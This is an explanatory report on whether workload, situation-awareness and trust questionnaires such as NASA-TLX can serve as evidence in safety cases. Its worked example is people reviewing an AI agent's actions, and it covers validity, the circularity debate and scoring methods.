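# Workload, situation awareness and trust measures as evidence in safety cases

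## What do these instruments measure, and what must a safety claim get from them?

Workload, situation awareness and trust in automation are psychological quantities that researchers measure in people who operate or supervise machines. The measures come from human factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems, and much of the early work concerned aviation. Well-known instruments include NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire; SAGAT, a technique for testing situation awareness in a simulator; and the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS). Engineers who must show that a system with a human operator is safe often cite such scores as evidence. Developers of AI systems can do the same when they rely on people to review what those systems do.

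Nobody can observe workload, awareness or trust directly, so researchers infer them from ratings, answers or behaviour. Psychologists call such a quantity a construct. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction, gives creativity as a parallel, which we also infer from what a person does and makes.

### The three constructs

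Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, treated workload as the burden on an operator of reaching a particular level of performance. This burden depends on the person as well as the task. A learner and a taxi driver may both park in the same tight gap at the first attempt, but the learner finds it harder and so has a higher workload for the same performance. Researchers usually measure workload by asking people, during a task or just after it, to rate such things as mental demand and time pressure. NASA-TLX has six of these rating scales.

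This is one of many definitions of workload. Babaei and colleagues cite a review that counted 68, and they group definitions by whether they place workload in the task's demands, the operator's effort, the resulting performance or some mixture of these. People who fill in the questionnaires differ in similar ways about what workload means. Hart and Staveland noted that one person's rating may reflect how difficult the task was and another's how hard he tried, and that nobody can tell from the number alone what a rating reflects.

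The most commonly cited definition of situation awareness comes from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* explains that she divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. For example, a driver sees a ball roll out between parked cars (perception), realises that a child may be behind it (comprehension) and expects the child to reach the road within a second or two (projection). A person can reach one level without reaching the next. Inexperienced drivers might see the same things as experienced ones but fail to grasp their significance, according to *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review of research on drivers' gaze. To measure situation awareness, researchers usually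 freeze a simulation and ask factual questions about it (SAGAT), ask such questions while the task continues and time the answers (SPAM), or have people rate their own awareness (SART).

In Endsley's model, situation awareness comes before a decision, and the decision before an action, so an operator with an accurate picture of the situation can still decide badly, or decide well and act too late. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) adds that the action changes the situation, so the operator has to perceive it again.

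*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar city trusts her satnav if she believes it will get her to the airport in time. Researchers usually measure this attitude by asking people how much they agree with statements about the system, as in the 12-item TIAS.

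Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance, which is behaviour, such as taking the turn that a satnav recommends. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an automated aid and have no time to switch it on, and a driver may doubt her satnav but follow it because she has no map. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so risked losing the benefits of automation. A high trust score could reflect either a sound judgement of a good system or misplaced trust like that of the Royal Majesty's crew, so a reader needs to know how reliable the system was before drawing any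 conclusion from the score.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to industrial disasters, including the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes how claim, evidence and argument fit together. The claim states the property at issue. The evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour. The argument gives reasons to think this evidence is enough, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until evidence directly supports each one.

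Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and supporting documents define which pump, what counts as routine and how much risk is acceptable. The argument then addresses the known hazards of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection one at a time. A critic can object that this list is incomplete, and in the example the critic is right, because earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions that the list omitted.

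Rushby calls the steps in an argument of this kind inductive, meaning that the evidence gives strong grounds for the claim without guaranteeing it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which Hawkins, following the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, calls the warrant. A critic can rebut the claim with evidence that it is false, or undercut the argument by attacking the warrant, which leaves open whether the claim is true. Most objections to questionnaire scores undercut the argument, since the operators may perform well even if the score is a poor reason to think so.

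Hawkins also limits the core of the argument to material that bears directly on the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Material that only raises confidence in the argument, such as a record of staff competence, belongs in a separate part. Under this rule, a workload score belongs in the core argument only if too much or too little workload is among the causes of harm.

### From a score to a risk of harm

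Suppose a company runs an AI agent that takes actions such as deleting files or making payments, and a person must approve each action first. The company's safety case claims that "reviewers will stop unsafe actions by an AI agent" and offers as evidence a trial in which the reviewers gave low ratings on NASA-TLX. To get from those ratings to safety, a reader has to accept four inferences: from the score to the construct, from the construct to performance in the test, from performance in the test to performance in operation, and from performance in operation to the risk of harm.

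The low ratings should at least mean that the reviewers' workload was low. Hart and Staveland conceded that there is no objective standard for checking this. Workload has no physical unit, and its zero point and upper limit are unclear. Hart (2006) adds in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, a survey of 550 studies, that people's ratings of a task can change if they have just experienced something very different. Reviewers who came to the trial from a harder job might have rated even demanding work as light.

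Even if workload really was low, that could be because the screen showed the reviewers just what they needed, or because they approved every action after a glance. If they only glanced, the low score is a symptom of the failure that the claim denies. Hart found that workload ratings may or may not correlate with performance. People sometimes perform well while under unacceptable strain, and monitoring work that looks undemanding can produce very high workload through boredom.

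The trial also differs from the job. In the trial, perhaps one action in ten was unsafe and the reviewers knew that someone was watching them, whereas at work a reviewer might meet one unsafe action in a month, at the end of a shift. Researchers can seldom collect the same scores on the job instead, because questionnaires are usually impractical during operations (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*) and SAGAT's need to freeze a simulation limits its use in real settings (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*).

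Simple arithmetic covers the last step. If the agent proposes N actions a day, a share p of them is unsafe, and reviewers stop a fraction d of the unsafe ones, then the number of unsafe actions that get through each day is

N × p × (1 − d).

If there are 10,000 actions a day, one in 1,000 is unsafe, and reviewers stop 90% of the unsafe ones, one unsafe action gets through every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the action does and whether someone can reverse it. The workload score is not part of the expression, so it can bear on the claim only as indirect evidence about d, and only if the first three inferences hold.

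Each inference raises its own questions:

| Inference | What must be true in the example | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Score to construct | Low ratings mean that reviewing cost the reviewers little | Does a NASA-TLX score measure workload? Do SAGAT probes measure situation awareness? What does a score on a trust scale show? |
| Construct to performance in the test | Low workload went with catching the unsafe actions | Are the constructs real causes of performance or only labels for it? Do the scores predict how well people perform? |
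| Performance in the test to performance in operation | Reviewers catch at work what they caught in the trial | How much do test conditions change the scores? What have studies of people overseeing AI found? |
| Performance in operation to risk of harm | The unsafe actions that get through are few enough and mild enough | What score is good enough, and how many participants does it take to show it? |

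What the scores can support in a safety case for human oversight of AI depends on all four rows.

### Validity, reliability and correlation

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two threats to it. A measure can cover too little of the construct, as a workload scale would if its only question were about time pressure. Something outside the construct can also affect the score, such as a reviewer's wish to appear competent to her employer.

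Researchers often defend a measure by showing that it agrees with another measure of the same construct. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cautions that indicators may agree because they share a bias, so their agreement counts as evidence of validity only alongside a substantive account of why they measure the intended property. Two questionnaires completed by the same tired person within five minutes could easily share a bias.

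Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a separate outcome, such as errors at work. A measure can have predictive validity even if it doesn't measure what it is named for. If careless reviewers tick high numbers on a trust scale without reading the items, and also miss unsafe actions, high scores will predict misses but reflect carelessness, not trust. A company that responded by trying to lower trust would not address the cause of the misses.

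Sensitivity is a measure's ability to register a difference between conditions that should differ. (In signal detection, the study of how people pick out a target from its background, the word means a person's ability to tell faulty output from sound output.) Reliability is a measure's consistency when repeated. A measure can be sensitive and reliable but still inaccurate. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is sensitive, because it registers a gain of one kilogram, and reliable, because it gives the same reading each time for the same weight.

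Researchers express many of these relations with the correlation coefficient r, a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. If each person has a workload score x and a count of errors y, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The points lie exactly on a rising line when the correlation coefficient r is +1 and on a falling line when it is −1. When r is 0, a straight line does not help predict one value from the other. r² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so r = 0.5 corresponds to 25%. A correlation does not show that either quantity causes the other.

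Correlations shrink along a chain, even when each one would look respectable in a journal. Suppose the score correlates at 0.7 with true workload, workload at 0.5 with catches in the trial, and catches in the trial at 0.6 with catches at work. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects the stages, the correlation between the score and catches at work is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in those catches.

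### Comparing, diagnosing and showing that a system is safe enough

How much validity a score needs depends on its use. Babaei and colleagues describe designers who collect workload scores early to refine a design and again at the end to compare alternatives. Comparison requires the least validity. For example, a team might have the same reviewers try two approval screens and look for the one with the lower workload. Hart and Staveland found that people disagree widely about the absolute rating of a task but rank tasks quite consistently. A reviewer who always rates low does so for both screens, so her habit cancels out when the team compares the scores.

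A team using these measures for diagnosis already knows that the reviewers are struggling and wants to find out why. Hart counted the separate ratings in NASA-TLX among its lasting strengths, because high time pressure needs a different fix from high frustration. Some users have objected that the ratings often rise and fall together. Hart replied that they all measure some aspect of the same underlying entity, which supports using the overall score more than it supports using the separate ratings for diagnosis. A mistaken diagnosis may lead to a wasted redesign, but the next round of testing has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

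Showing that a system is safe enough requires an absolute level, so someone has to set an acceptance criterion, the result that counts as a pass, before the test begins. A comparison cannot supply that level, because reviewers using the better of two screens may still let through too many unsafe actions. A correlation cannot supply it either, because the bathroom scale's readings correlate perfectly with true weight and are all five kilograms out. Hart and Staveland warned that absolute judgements of workload are not generally meaningful, and in 2006 Hart still thought the field was a long way from a usable "redline", the point at which workload is too high. All four inferences must also hold at once, for the people who will do the job and in the place where they will do it, and a false pass puts an unsafe system into service. To set a redline for the agent's reviewers, the company would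 have to know the level of workload at which they begin to miss too many unsafe actions. It could learn that only by counting the misses, and the count would be better evidence for the claim than the workload score.

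## Are workload, situation awareness and trust real causes of performance or only labels for it?

Using a low workload score to support the claim that reviewers will stop an AI agent's unsafe actions assumes that workload affects how well they review. Using situation awareness or trust scores this way requires a similar assumption. Since the 1990s, some human factors researchers have argued that people use these terms to redescribe good or bad performance after the event, and that the terms do not name its causes. Researchers were still debating this in the journal *Ergonomics* in 2025.

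### The charge of circularity

De Winter (2014) recounts in *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* that the psychologist John Flach cautioned in 1995 against treating situation awareness as a cause inside the operator's mind. Flach thought it was an all too convenient explanation.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extended the criticism to folk models, which are commonsense explanations of behaviour that pass for scientific ones. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works. They argued that a folk model substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into things that researchers can measure, that no observation can show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations far from those it came from. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015),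 in *Situation awareness*, an editorial on a later round of the debate, describe the resulting circular reasoning, in which loss of awareness explains the operator's error and the error is taken as proof that he had lost awareness.

Suppose an operator at a fuel depot is filling a tank. The gauge sticks at 60%, so he keeps pumping and the tank overflows. The investigators write that he overfilled the tank because he had lost situation awareness. When asked how they know, they say that an aware operator would have stopped the pump. Their only evidence for the loss of awareness is therefore the overflow, which is what they set out to explain.

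The explanation would also fit almost any other cause. The investigators would have written the same sentence if the operator had fallen asleep or confused two tanks. A finding favours one cause over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second, so its weight depends on a ratio such as

P(finding | gauge stuck) / P(finding | operator asleep).

Investigators would report lost awareness whether the gauge had stuck or the operator had fallen asleep, so the probability of that finding is 1 under either cause, and the ratio is also 1. The finding therefore gives no reason to prefer either cause. The cause matters because the fix for a stuck gauge is a second sensor, while the fix for a sleeping operator is shorter shifts.

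In a safety case, the same circular reasoning makes evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the depot tries out a new display and reports that nobody overfilled a tank and that the operators maintained good situation awareness. If the depot inferred their awareness from the absence of overflows, it has counted one piece of evidence twice. Claims about trust can be circular too, when the only sign that reviewers trusted an AI system too much is that they approved a bad action. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, but this distinction prevents the circularity only if researchers measure the two separately.

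Dekker also objected on moral grounds. Carsten and Vanderhaegen report that he associated the term "situation awareness" with a culture of blaming individuals and ignoring deficiencies in the system. At the depot, reporting that the operator lost awareness draws attention to the operator and away from the gauge.

### The replies

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) responded by defending all three constructs in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that the constructs are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports. If they are right, the reasoning need not be circular, because a researcher could find that an operator's awareness was poor without waiting for a mistake.

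Parasuraman and colleagues also rejected the charge that these constructs cannot be falsified. De Winter quotes their view that a construct such as workload "is not a statement of fact", so it makes no sense to ask whether the construct itself is false. An experiment can still refute a statement that uses it, for example that a second radio channel raises an air traffic controller's workload and slows her replies. This is a fair answer, but it means that defenders of a construct cannot present it as a discovery about the operator's mind. They have to defend it as useful, and Parasuraman and colleagues did stress its usefulness in prediction.

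Critics usually target Endsley's three-level definition of situation awareness. She replied in the 2015 round that situation awareness is a distinct construct with a theory behind it, that it helps designers find ways to improve a system, and that using it does not imply blaming the operator. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, called the folk-model critique "thoroughly debunked". They relied on the 2008 paper and on a review by Endsley in which most studies with objective measures found that awareness predicted performance.

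Circularity is a much more serious objection to accident reports than to experiments. Nobody measured the depot operator's awareness before the overflow. In a SAGAT trial, the experimenter would ask him how full the tank was and compare his answer with the true level. If he said 60% when the tank was 90% full, he had a false belief, even if he later happened to stop in time. Self-ratings are more open to this objection, because an operator who fills in SART after an overflow knows that he failed and may rate his awareness low for that reason. NASA-TLX has a similar weakness, since people rate their own performance on one of its six scales.

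An independent measure of awareness still does not show that awareness prevents overflows. Skill could explain both why operators answer the probes correctly and why they avoid overflows. To separate the effect of awareness from that of skill, an experimenter could tell a random half of the operators the true level of the tank and compare how many in each half stop the pump in time. A difference would show that knowing the level prevents overflows. That claim is much narrower than one about situation awareness in general, and it comes close to following Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to break large constructs into measurable specifics.

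### What would count as a test

Endsley and Sasangohar treat prediction of performance as the test. They criticise a less favourable analysis of the evidence for ignoring how different aspects of awareness should relate to different aspects of performance. This argument could excuse weak results unless researchers name the links in advance, which could make the theory easier to refute. At the depot, answers about a tank's level should predict overflows, while answers about the wind direction should not. If both predicted overflows equally well, the scores would probably reflect something more general, such as alertness.

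De Winter and Eisma (2024, *Ergonomics & Human Factors*) argue that workload and situation awareness scores predict performance less well than the field supposes. They accept asking people how demanding a task is, or testing whether operators understand their surroundings, but object when researchers treat the answers as signs of a psychological entity. In a reply to their critics, de Winter and Eisma (2025, *Ergonomics & Human Factors*) accept that awareness scores predict performance to some extent. But they note that self-reports of almost any kind, including ratings of self-confidence, correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5 in studies that compare individuals. A correlation in that range is therefore poor evidence that a self-rating measures awareness in particular.

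They ask for tests of whether "low situation awareness" differs from being distracted, being forgetful or believing that one could have done better. One such test is the multitrait-multimethod approach, which measures at least two constructs by at least two methods each. For example, a researcher could measure awareness and distraction, each by a questionnaire and an objective test. If the two awareness measures correlated at only 0.2 while the two questionnaires correlated at −0.7, the questionnaires would have something in common, perhaps how well people think they did, but there would be little evidence that they measure awareness specifically. If the two awareness measures instead correlated at 0.7 and the two questionnaires at only −0.2, there would be a good case for treating awareness as separate from distraction.

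Dekker and Hollnagel would focus on characteristics of performance rather than inferred states of mind. For the depot, they would presumably ask whether operators notice a rising level, how soon they act and what gets in their way. The defenders could supply such data too, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether "awareness" adds anything to it.

### Representational and operational measurement

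De Winter traces the dispute to an older one about what measurement is. Between 1932 and 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether sensations can be measured. One of its targets was a loudness scale by the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens. The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member, held that measurement requires an operation of addition. Two one-kilogram weights balance a two-kilogram weight, but there is no comparable way to add one sensation to another. The committee concluded that psychological attributes are not quantities. Stevens responded with a broader definition of measurement as assigning numbers to objects or events by a consistent rule.

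The statistician David Hand later described two aspects of measurement. In representational measurement, relations between numbers stand for relations between real things, so a heavier rock gets a larger number. In operational measurement, the procedure defines the attribute and the aim is to predict something. For example, a quality-of-life scale may help predict suicide even if no single property of a person corresponds to "quality of life". Hand placed measures on a continuum between the two, and de Winter puts workload and situation awareness near the operational end.

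*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) develops both approaches. It begins with the fact that questionnaires, bodily signals and reaction times often give conflicting results about workload, though a single underlying state ought to affect all of them. This is not a serious problem for the operational approach, which treats a NASA-TLX score as just the result of how people filled in the form and how the researcher processed their answers. Researchers could drop the word "workload" and still use the scores to improve a driver training programme, if the scores predicted how well trainees drove.

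Some researchers think operationalism gives up too much. Matthews and colleagues report that Dekker called it an "ethical cop-out". De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, compare mental workload with physical work. We can measure the force needed to lift a box, but how hard the lift is depends on the lifter's fitness and training. By this analogy, workload could be real but always relative to a person.

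In their representational approach, Matthews and colleagues suggest that a workload score does reflect something real, namely people's judgement of how taxed they are in light of their own goals and standards. In three studies that they cite, people with higher NASA-TLX scores felt more threatened by the task (correlations of 0.30 to 0.45) and less in control of it (−0.29 to −0.37). In two of the three, the overall workload score was unrelated to performance. They concede that the evidence for this interpretation is still thin, but the interpretation would explain how a questionnaire can record people's experience of a task fairly well and yet be a poor indicator of how well they did it.

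### Awareness as a property of the whole system

Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton accept much of Dekker's argument but keep the concept of situation awareness. Carsten and Vanderhaegen explain that the three apply it to the system, including all the operators and the relevant equipment, rather than to the individual. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes this "distributed" situation awareness as emerging from interactions among people, tools and interfaces. It differs from team awareness, which combines what all the members know, and from shared awareness, which is the knowledge they have in common.

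Measuring situation awareness in each person rather than across the whole system can reverse the verdict on a design. A fuel depot operator may not know how full a tank is, but this may not matter if a separate sensor closes the valve at 95%. The operator would fail a question about the level even though the depot was safe. Conversely, two operators might answer every question about their own tanks correctly, yet fuel could spill because neither knew that a pipe between the tanks was open.

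Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticise the widespread view that people are components of work systems, which they trace to a mechanical analogy at least as old as Newton. Their criticism is a warning against assigning a reviewer a fixed detection rate, as an engineer might assign a valve a failure rate. De Winter and Eisma have the opposite worry, that systems thinking connects everything to everything else and leaves nothing testable. Researchers can reduce that risk by stating before a trial which information must reach which person or device, and by when. Moens and colleagues conclude that what counts as situation awareness depends on the context and the unit of analysis, so a score means little unless its user says whose awareness it describes.

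### What a safety case must show on each view

Suppose again that a company offers low NASA-TLX ratings as evidence that its reviewers will stop an AI agent's unsafe actions. If it holds that the ratings reflect a real state, it has to say what that state is and defend the measurement. Matthews and colleagues draw on professional standards for psychological tests to list what someone would need in order to set a redline:

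- the questions suit the kind of work;
- distortions such as a wish to look good do not contaminate the answers;
- the answers fit together as they should if one state lies behind them;
- the scores predict performance and objective signs of strain in the way the theory implies;
- using the scores in design decisions leads to better performance or safety.

They judge the second and third requirements generally hard for workload questionnaires to meet, partly because researchers have neglected them. A company that could meet all five would have a tested theory to help it carry results over to new conditions. Suppose it wants to add spoken alerts to an approval screen. The alerts will compete with the text on the screen if people have a single pool of attention, but reviewers may cope with both if sight and hearing draw on partly separate pools. The company can use the theory it has tested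 to judge whether its old trial is still a guide.

On the operational view, the company can leave open what the ratings measure, but it must show that they predict missed unsafe actions among its own reviewers, using its own screen and agent. Without a theory of which changes matter, it would need new evidence after any substantial change to these. It would also have to compare the ratings with other predictors. Matthews and colleagues imagine an automated car that predicts a driver's errors from sensors without calculating workload, and for reviewers, the time spent on each approval might predict errors better than a questionnaire. The ratings would also be hard to include in the core of the safety argument under Hawkins's rule, because on a purely operational view the company does not claim that they measure a cause of harm.

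A company that accepts the folk-model critique would leave the ratings out of its safety case and report which unsafe actions reviewers caught and under what conditions they missed the others. If it prefers the distributed view, it would test the whole system: what the agent discloses, what the screen displays, who else sees the request and whether anyone can still stop the action. It could not learn these things by averaging the reviewers' individual awareness scores.

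The company might call workload a real state when it argues that the trial results will hold at work, then call the workload score only a predictor when a critic asks what it measures. But the argument about the trial results depends on workload being a real state, so a reviewer of the safety case should ask the company to choose one view and supply the evidence that view requires.

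## Does a NASA-TLX score measure workload?

A NASA-TLX score combines six ratings that closely match what people say when asked directly about their overall workload, so it is a reasonable record of how taxing they found the task. It is less clear that the ratings reflect a single quantity called workload. Many published scores are also hard to interpret because researchers don't say how they calculated them.

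### How Hart and Staveland built the index

Hart and Staveland first asked people in a wide range of occupations which of 19 factors they considered equivalent to workload, related to it or unrelated. More than 60% thought that at least 14 of the factors were equivalent to workload. Hart and Staveland tested these 14 in laboratory tasks and simulated flights, then settled on scales for nine factors and a tenth scale for overall workload.

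They then analysed 3,461 sets of ratings by 247 people in 16 experiments, with tasks that ranged from mental arithmetic to flying a simulated aircraft. They looked for scales that responded to changes in the task, rose and fell with overall workload and added information that the other scales did not. They dropped stress, fatigue and type of activity. They split task difficulty into mental and physical demand to show where the difficulty came from, and merged mental and physical effort into one scale. They called this merger arbitrary but wanted no more than six scales, so that people could fill them in during operational work.

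NASA-TLX does not measure fatigue, which matters for people who review an AI agent's actions over long shifts. Fatigue had little relation to overall workload in these experiments, but most of the experimenters had not tried to vary it. A low NASA-TLX score is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer is still alert in the seventh hour of a shift.

To validate the new index, Hart and Staveland had six men perform 13 tasks in repeated blocks of trials. The six scales together accounted for 86% of the variation in the men's ratings of overall workload. This shows that the index can replace a direct question about overall workload. But the same men supplied both sets of ratings, so the two sets may share a bias.

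### From six ratings to one score

After rating a task on the six scales, the person looks at every possible pair of scales and picks the one that contributed more to the workload of the task. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, which can be anything from 0 to 5, and the six weights add up to 15. The score is the weighted mean:

score = Σ(weight × rating) / 15.

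Suppose a reviewer of an AI agent's actions gives these answers after an hour's work:

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and searching the task required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure she felt | 60 | 4 | 240 |
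| Performance | How successful she thinks she was, from good (low) to poor (high) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 295 | 15 | 915 |

Her weighted score is 915 / 15 = 61.0. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which they call the raw score. Hers is 295 / 6 = 49.2.

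Most of this gap comes from physical demand, which has zero weight in the weighted score and a weight of one sixth in the raw score. Without physical demand, the raw score would be 57.0. With the same six ratings, different choices among the pairs could have produced a weighted score as low as 36.3, which is below the raw score, or as high as 62.0.

Hart and Staveland introduced weights because people mean different things by workload. In the 16 experiments, people did the comparisons before the tasks, so the weights reflected their general idea of workload. The weighted scores varied less from person to person than direct ratings of overall workload, with a standard deviation of 39% of the mean compared with 48%. A plain average of the scales fell in between. But these weights did not make the scores much more sensitive to changes in the task, so Hart and Staveland switched to collecting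 weights for each task. They reported that this version was more sensitive than a direct rating.

Other researchers have doubted that the weights are worth the trouble. Babaei and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis by Thomas Nygren, who concluded that the reduction in variability came from averaging several ratings, not from weighting them. Hart found 29 studies that compared weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". This is reasonable advice for a team comparing two approval screens, as long as it scores both the same way.

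### When a report does not state its scoring

A company's safety case might report an average NASA-TLX score of 49 for its reviewers and compare it with a published score of 61 for similar work. If the company used raw scores and the published study used weighted ones, both groups could have given the same ratings, in which case the 12-point difference would come entirely from the weighting.

The gap between raw and weighted scores is often smaller than this. *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions* (Mansikka and Virtanen, 2026) reported a raw average of 43.2 and a weighted average of 47.0 for the same 711 sets of ratings, although the weights did not come from paired comparisons. A gap of about four points could still decide whether a system meets a pass mark.

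Reports often omit the information a reader would need to resolve this. Babaei and colleagues randomly sampled 75 papers from CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, that had measured workload. Fourteen papers reported using raw scores and two reported using weighted scores. Fourteen described changes to the scales, such as using seven points instead of the usual 21, and 20 compared the separate scales without calculating an overall score. Together, the papers used 22 terms for what the index measures, including "cognitive load" and "task difficulty".

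Only five of the papers said whether people answered on paper or on a screen. Hart and Staveland had found that ratings on a computer averaged seven points higher than ratings on paper, though the two methods ranked the tasks almost identically. The difference would not affect a comparison made entirely on computers, but a company could fail a fixed pass mark just because it had switched from paper forms to a computer.

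Even a "weighted" score can mean different things. In 1988 Hart and Staveland recommended collecting weights for each task or group of similar tasks. In 2006 Hart described weights that each person sets once, at the start of a study, according to their own definition of workload. If a report gives the six ratings, the weights and when people set those weights, readers can calculate whichever score they need.

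### One quantity or several?

If the six scales measured one quantity, their ratings should rise and fall together. Researchers test this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many ratings.

Mansikka and Virtanen used a closely related method, principal component analysis, on the ratings that 20 Finnish fighter pilots gave after missions in an F/A-18 simulator. They found two components that together accounted for 65% of the variation in the ratings. One component combined mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, and the other combined performance and effort. Physical demand was only weakly related to either component, as one might expect in a simulator that does not move.

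Among the pilots, effort had almost no relation to the component that included mental demand. This is surprising because effort and mental demand were the two scales that correlated most strongly with overall workload in Hart and Staveland's validation study, each at 0.84.

If ratings do split this way, an average can hide important differences. Suppose one reviewer rates mental demand, temporal demand and frustration at 80 but performance and effort at only 20. A second rates the first three at 40 and the other two at 80. Both rate physical demand at 10, so both have a raw score of 48.3. But the first feels rushed and annoyed and thinks she is doing well without trying hard, while the second is under less pressure but is working hard and thinks she is doing badly.

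The pilot data do not establish that workload has two parts. Each pilot contributed about 36 sets of ratings on average, so the habits of a few people could have shaped the result. If some pilots always gave high numbers for both effort and performance, these scales would look related even if they did not rise and fall together from one mission to the next. Babaei and colleagues found a single factor instead when they had 98 people type sentences and analysed the six NASA-TLX scales together with 17 scales from another questionnaire. That could be because the six have more in common with each other than with the other 17, which would not rule out divisions among them.

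Mansikka and Virtanen recommend a shorter index for simulator training, the average of mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. It correlated at 0.83 with the average of all six scales, which they took as evidence that three scales are nearly as good. But because the three scales are among the six, the two averages would correlate at √(3/6), or about 0.71, even if the six ratings were uncorrelated and had equal spread. A better test would be whether the short version agrees with a separate measure of workload as well as the full version does, which they leave to future research.

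### Workload or perceived difficulty?

People may only be reporting how difficult the task seemed. In Hart and Staveland's 16 experiments, ratings of task difficulty alone accounted for 69% of the variation in overall workload. Before the tasks, people had chosen time pressure as the most important part of workload, but it explained very little of the remaining variation once the analysis took difficulty into account.

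A difficult task should involve less workload when people stop trying to meet its demands. Hart and Staveland noted that people who face extreme demands may keep their workload down by dropping some of the work, lowering their standards or refusing to try any harder. For example, a reviewer who receives 300 complicated requests an hour and approves most of them unread has a difficult task but a fairly low workload. NASA-TLX mixes difficulty with workload, because people rate the task on its demand scales and themselves on its effort scale. A middling score could mean that the reviewer coped well with moderate demands or that she gave up on heavy ones.

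The 69% figure probably overstates how far people confuse workload with difficulty. Most of the experimenters changed workload by making the task harder, so the two usually rose together. To tell them apart, a researcher could give two groups of reviewers the same requests and pay only one group for accuracy. The difficulty would be the same for both, but the paid group would presumably work harder. If the index measures workload, that group should have higher scores.

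### Comparisons with other questionnaires

When Hart and Staveland developed NASA-TLX, the main alternative was the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). In SWAT, people rate time load, mental effort and psychological stress as low, medium or high. Each person first ranks cards showing all 27 combinations of these ratings, which creates a personal workload scale. Hart and Staveland objected that three levels are too few, since most tasks fall in the middle. They also argued that SWAT's analysis requires its three factors to be independent, but in their own data, similar ratings correlated at 0.45 or more in every experiment.

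They had a stake in the comparison but acknowledged that both methods were weak. In one tracking experiment, a change in difficulty had a large effect on performance but accounted for only 9% of the variation in scores on the nine-factor forerunner of NASA-TLX and 6% of the variation in SWAT scores. They thought neither method was sensitive enough to be a valid measure of workload, which is partly why they changed the weighting.

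A third questionnaire, the Workload Profile, asks how much a task drew on each of several kinds of attention, such as visual and verbal processing. Babaei and colleagues cite Susana Rubio and colleagues' 2004 comparison of all three questionnaires as part of the evidence that newer scales have outperformed NASA-TLX in other fields. Even so, only two of the 270 CHI papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload used something other than NASA-TLX, and one of these used a version of it adapted for driving.

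In their own experiment, Babaei and colleagues compared NASA-TLX with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), which has 17 items on demands such as short-term memory and recognising words. People typed with a single key while the computer highlighted groups of letters in turn. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version, and each person used only one version. People using the hard version needed 11.8 highlighting steps per character, compared with 5.6 for those using the easy version.

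Neither questionnaire detected the difference. The average raw NASA-TLX score was 52 for the easy version and 48 for the hard one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Scores on the two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, which is very low for two measures of the same thing.

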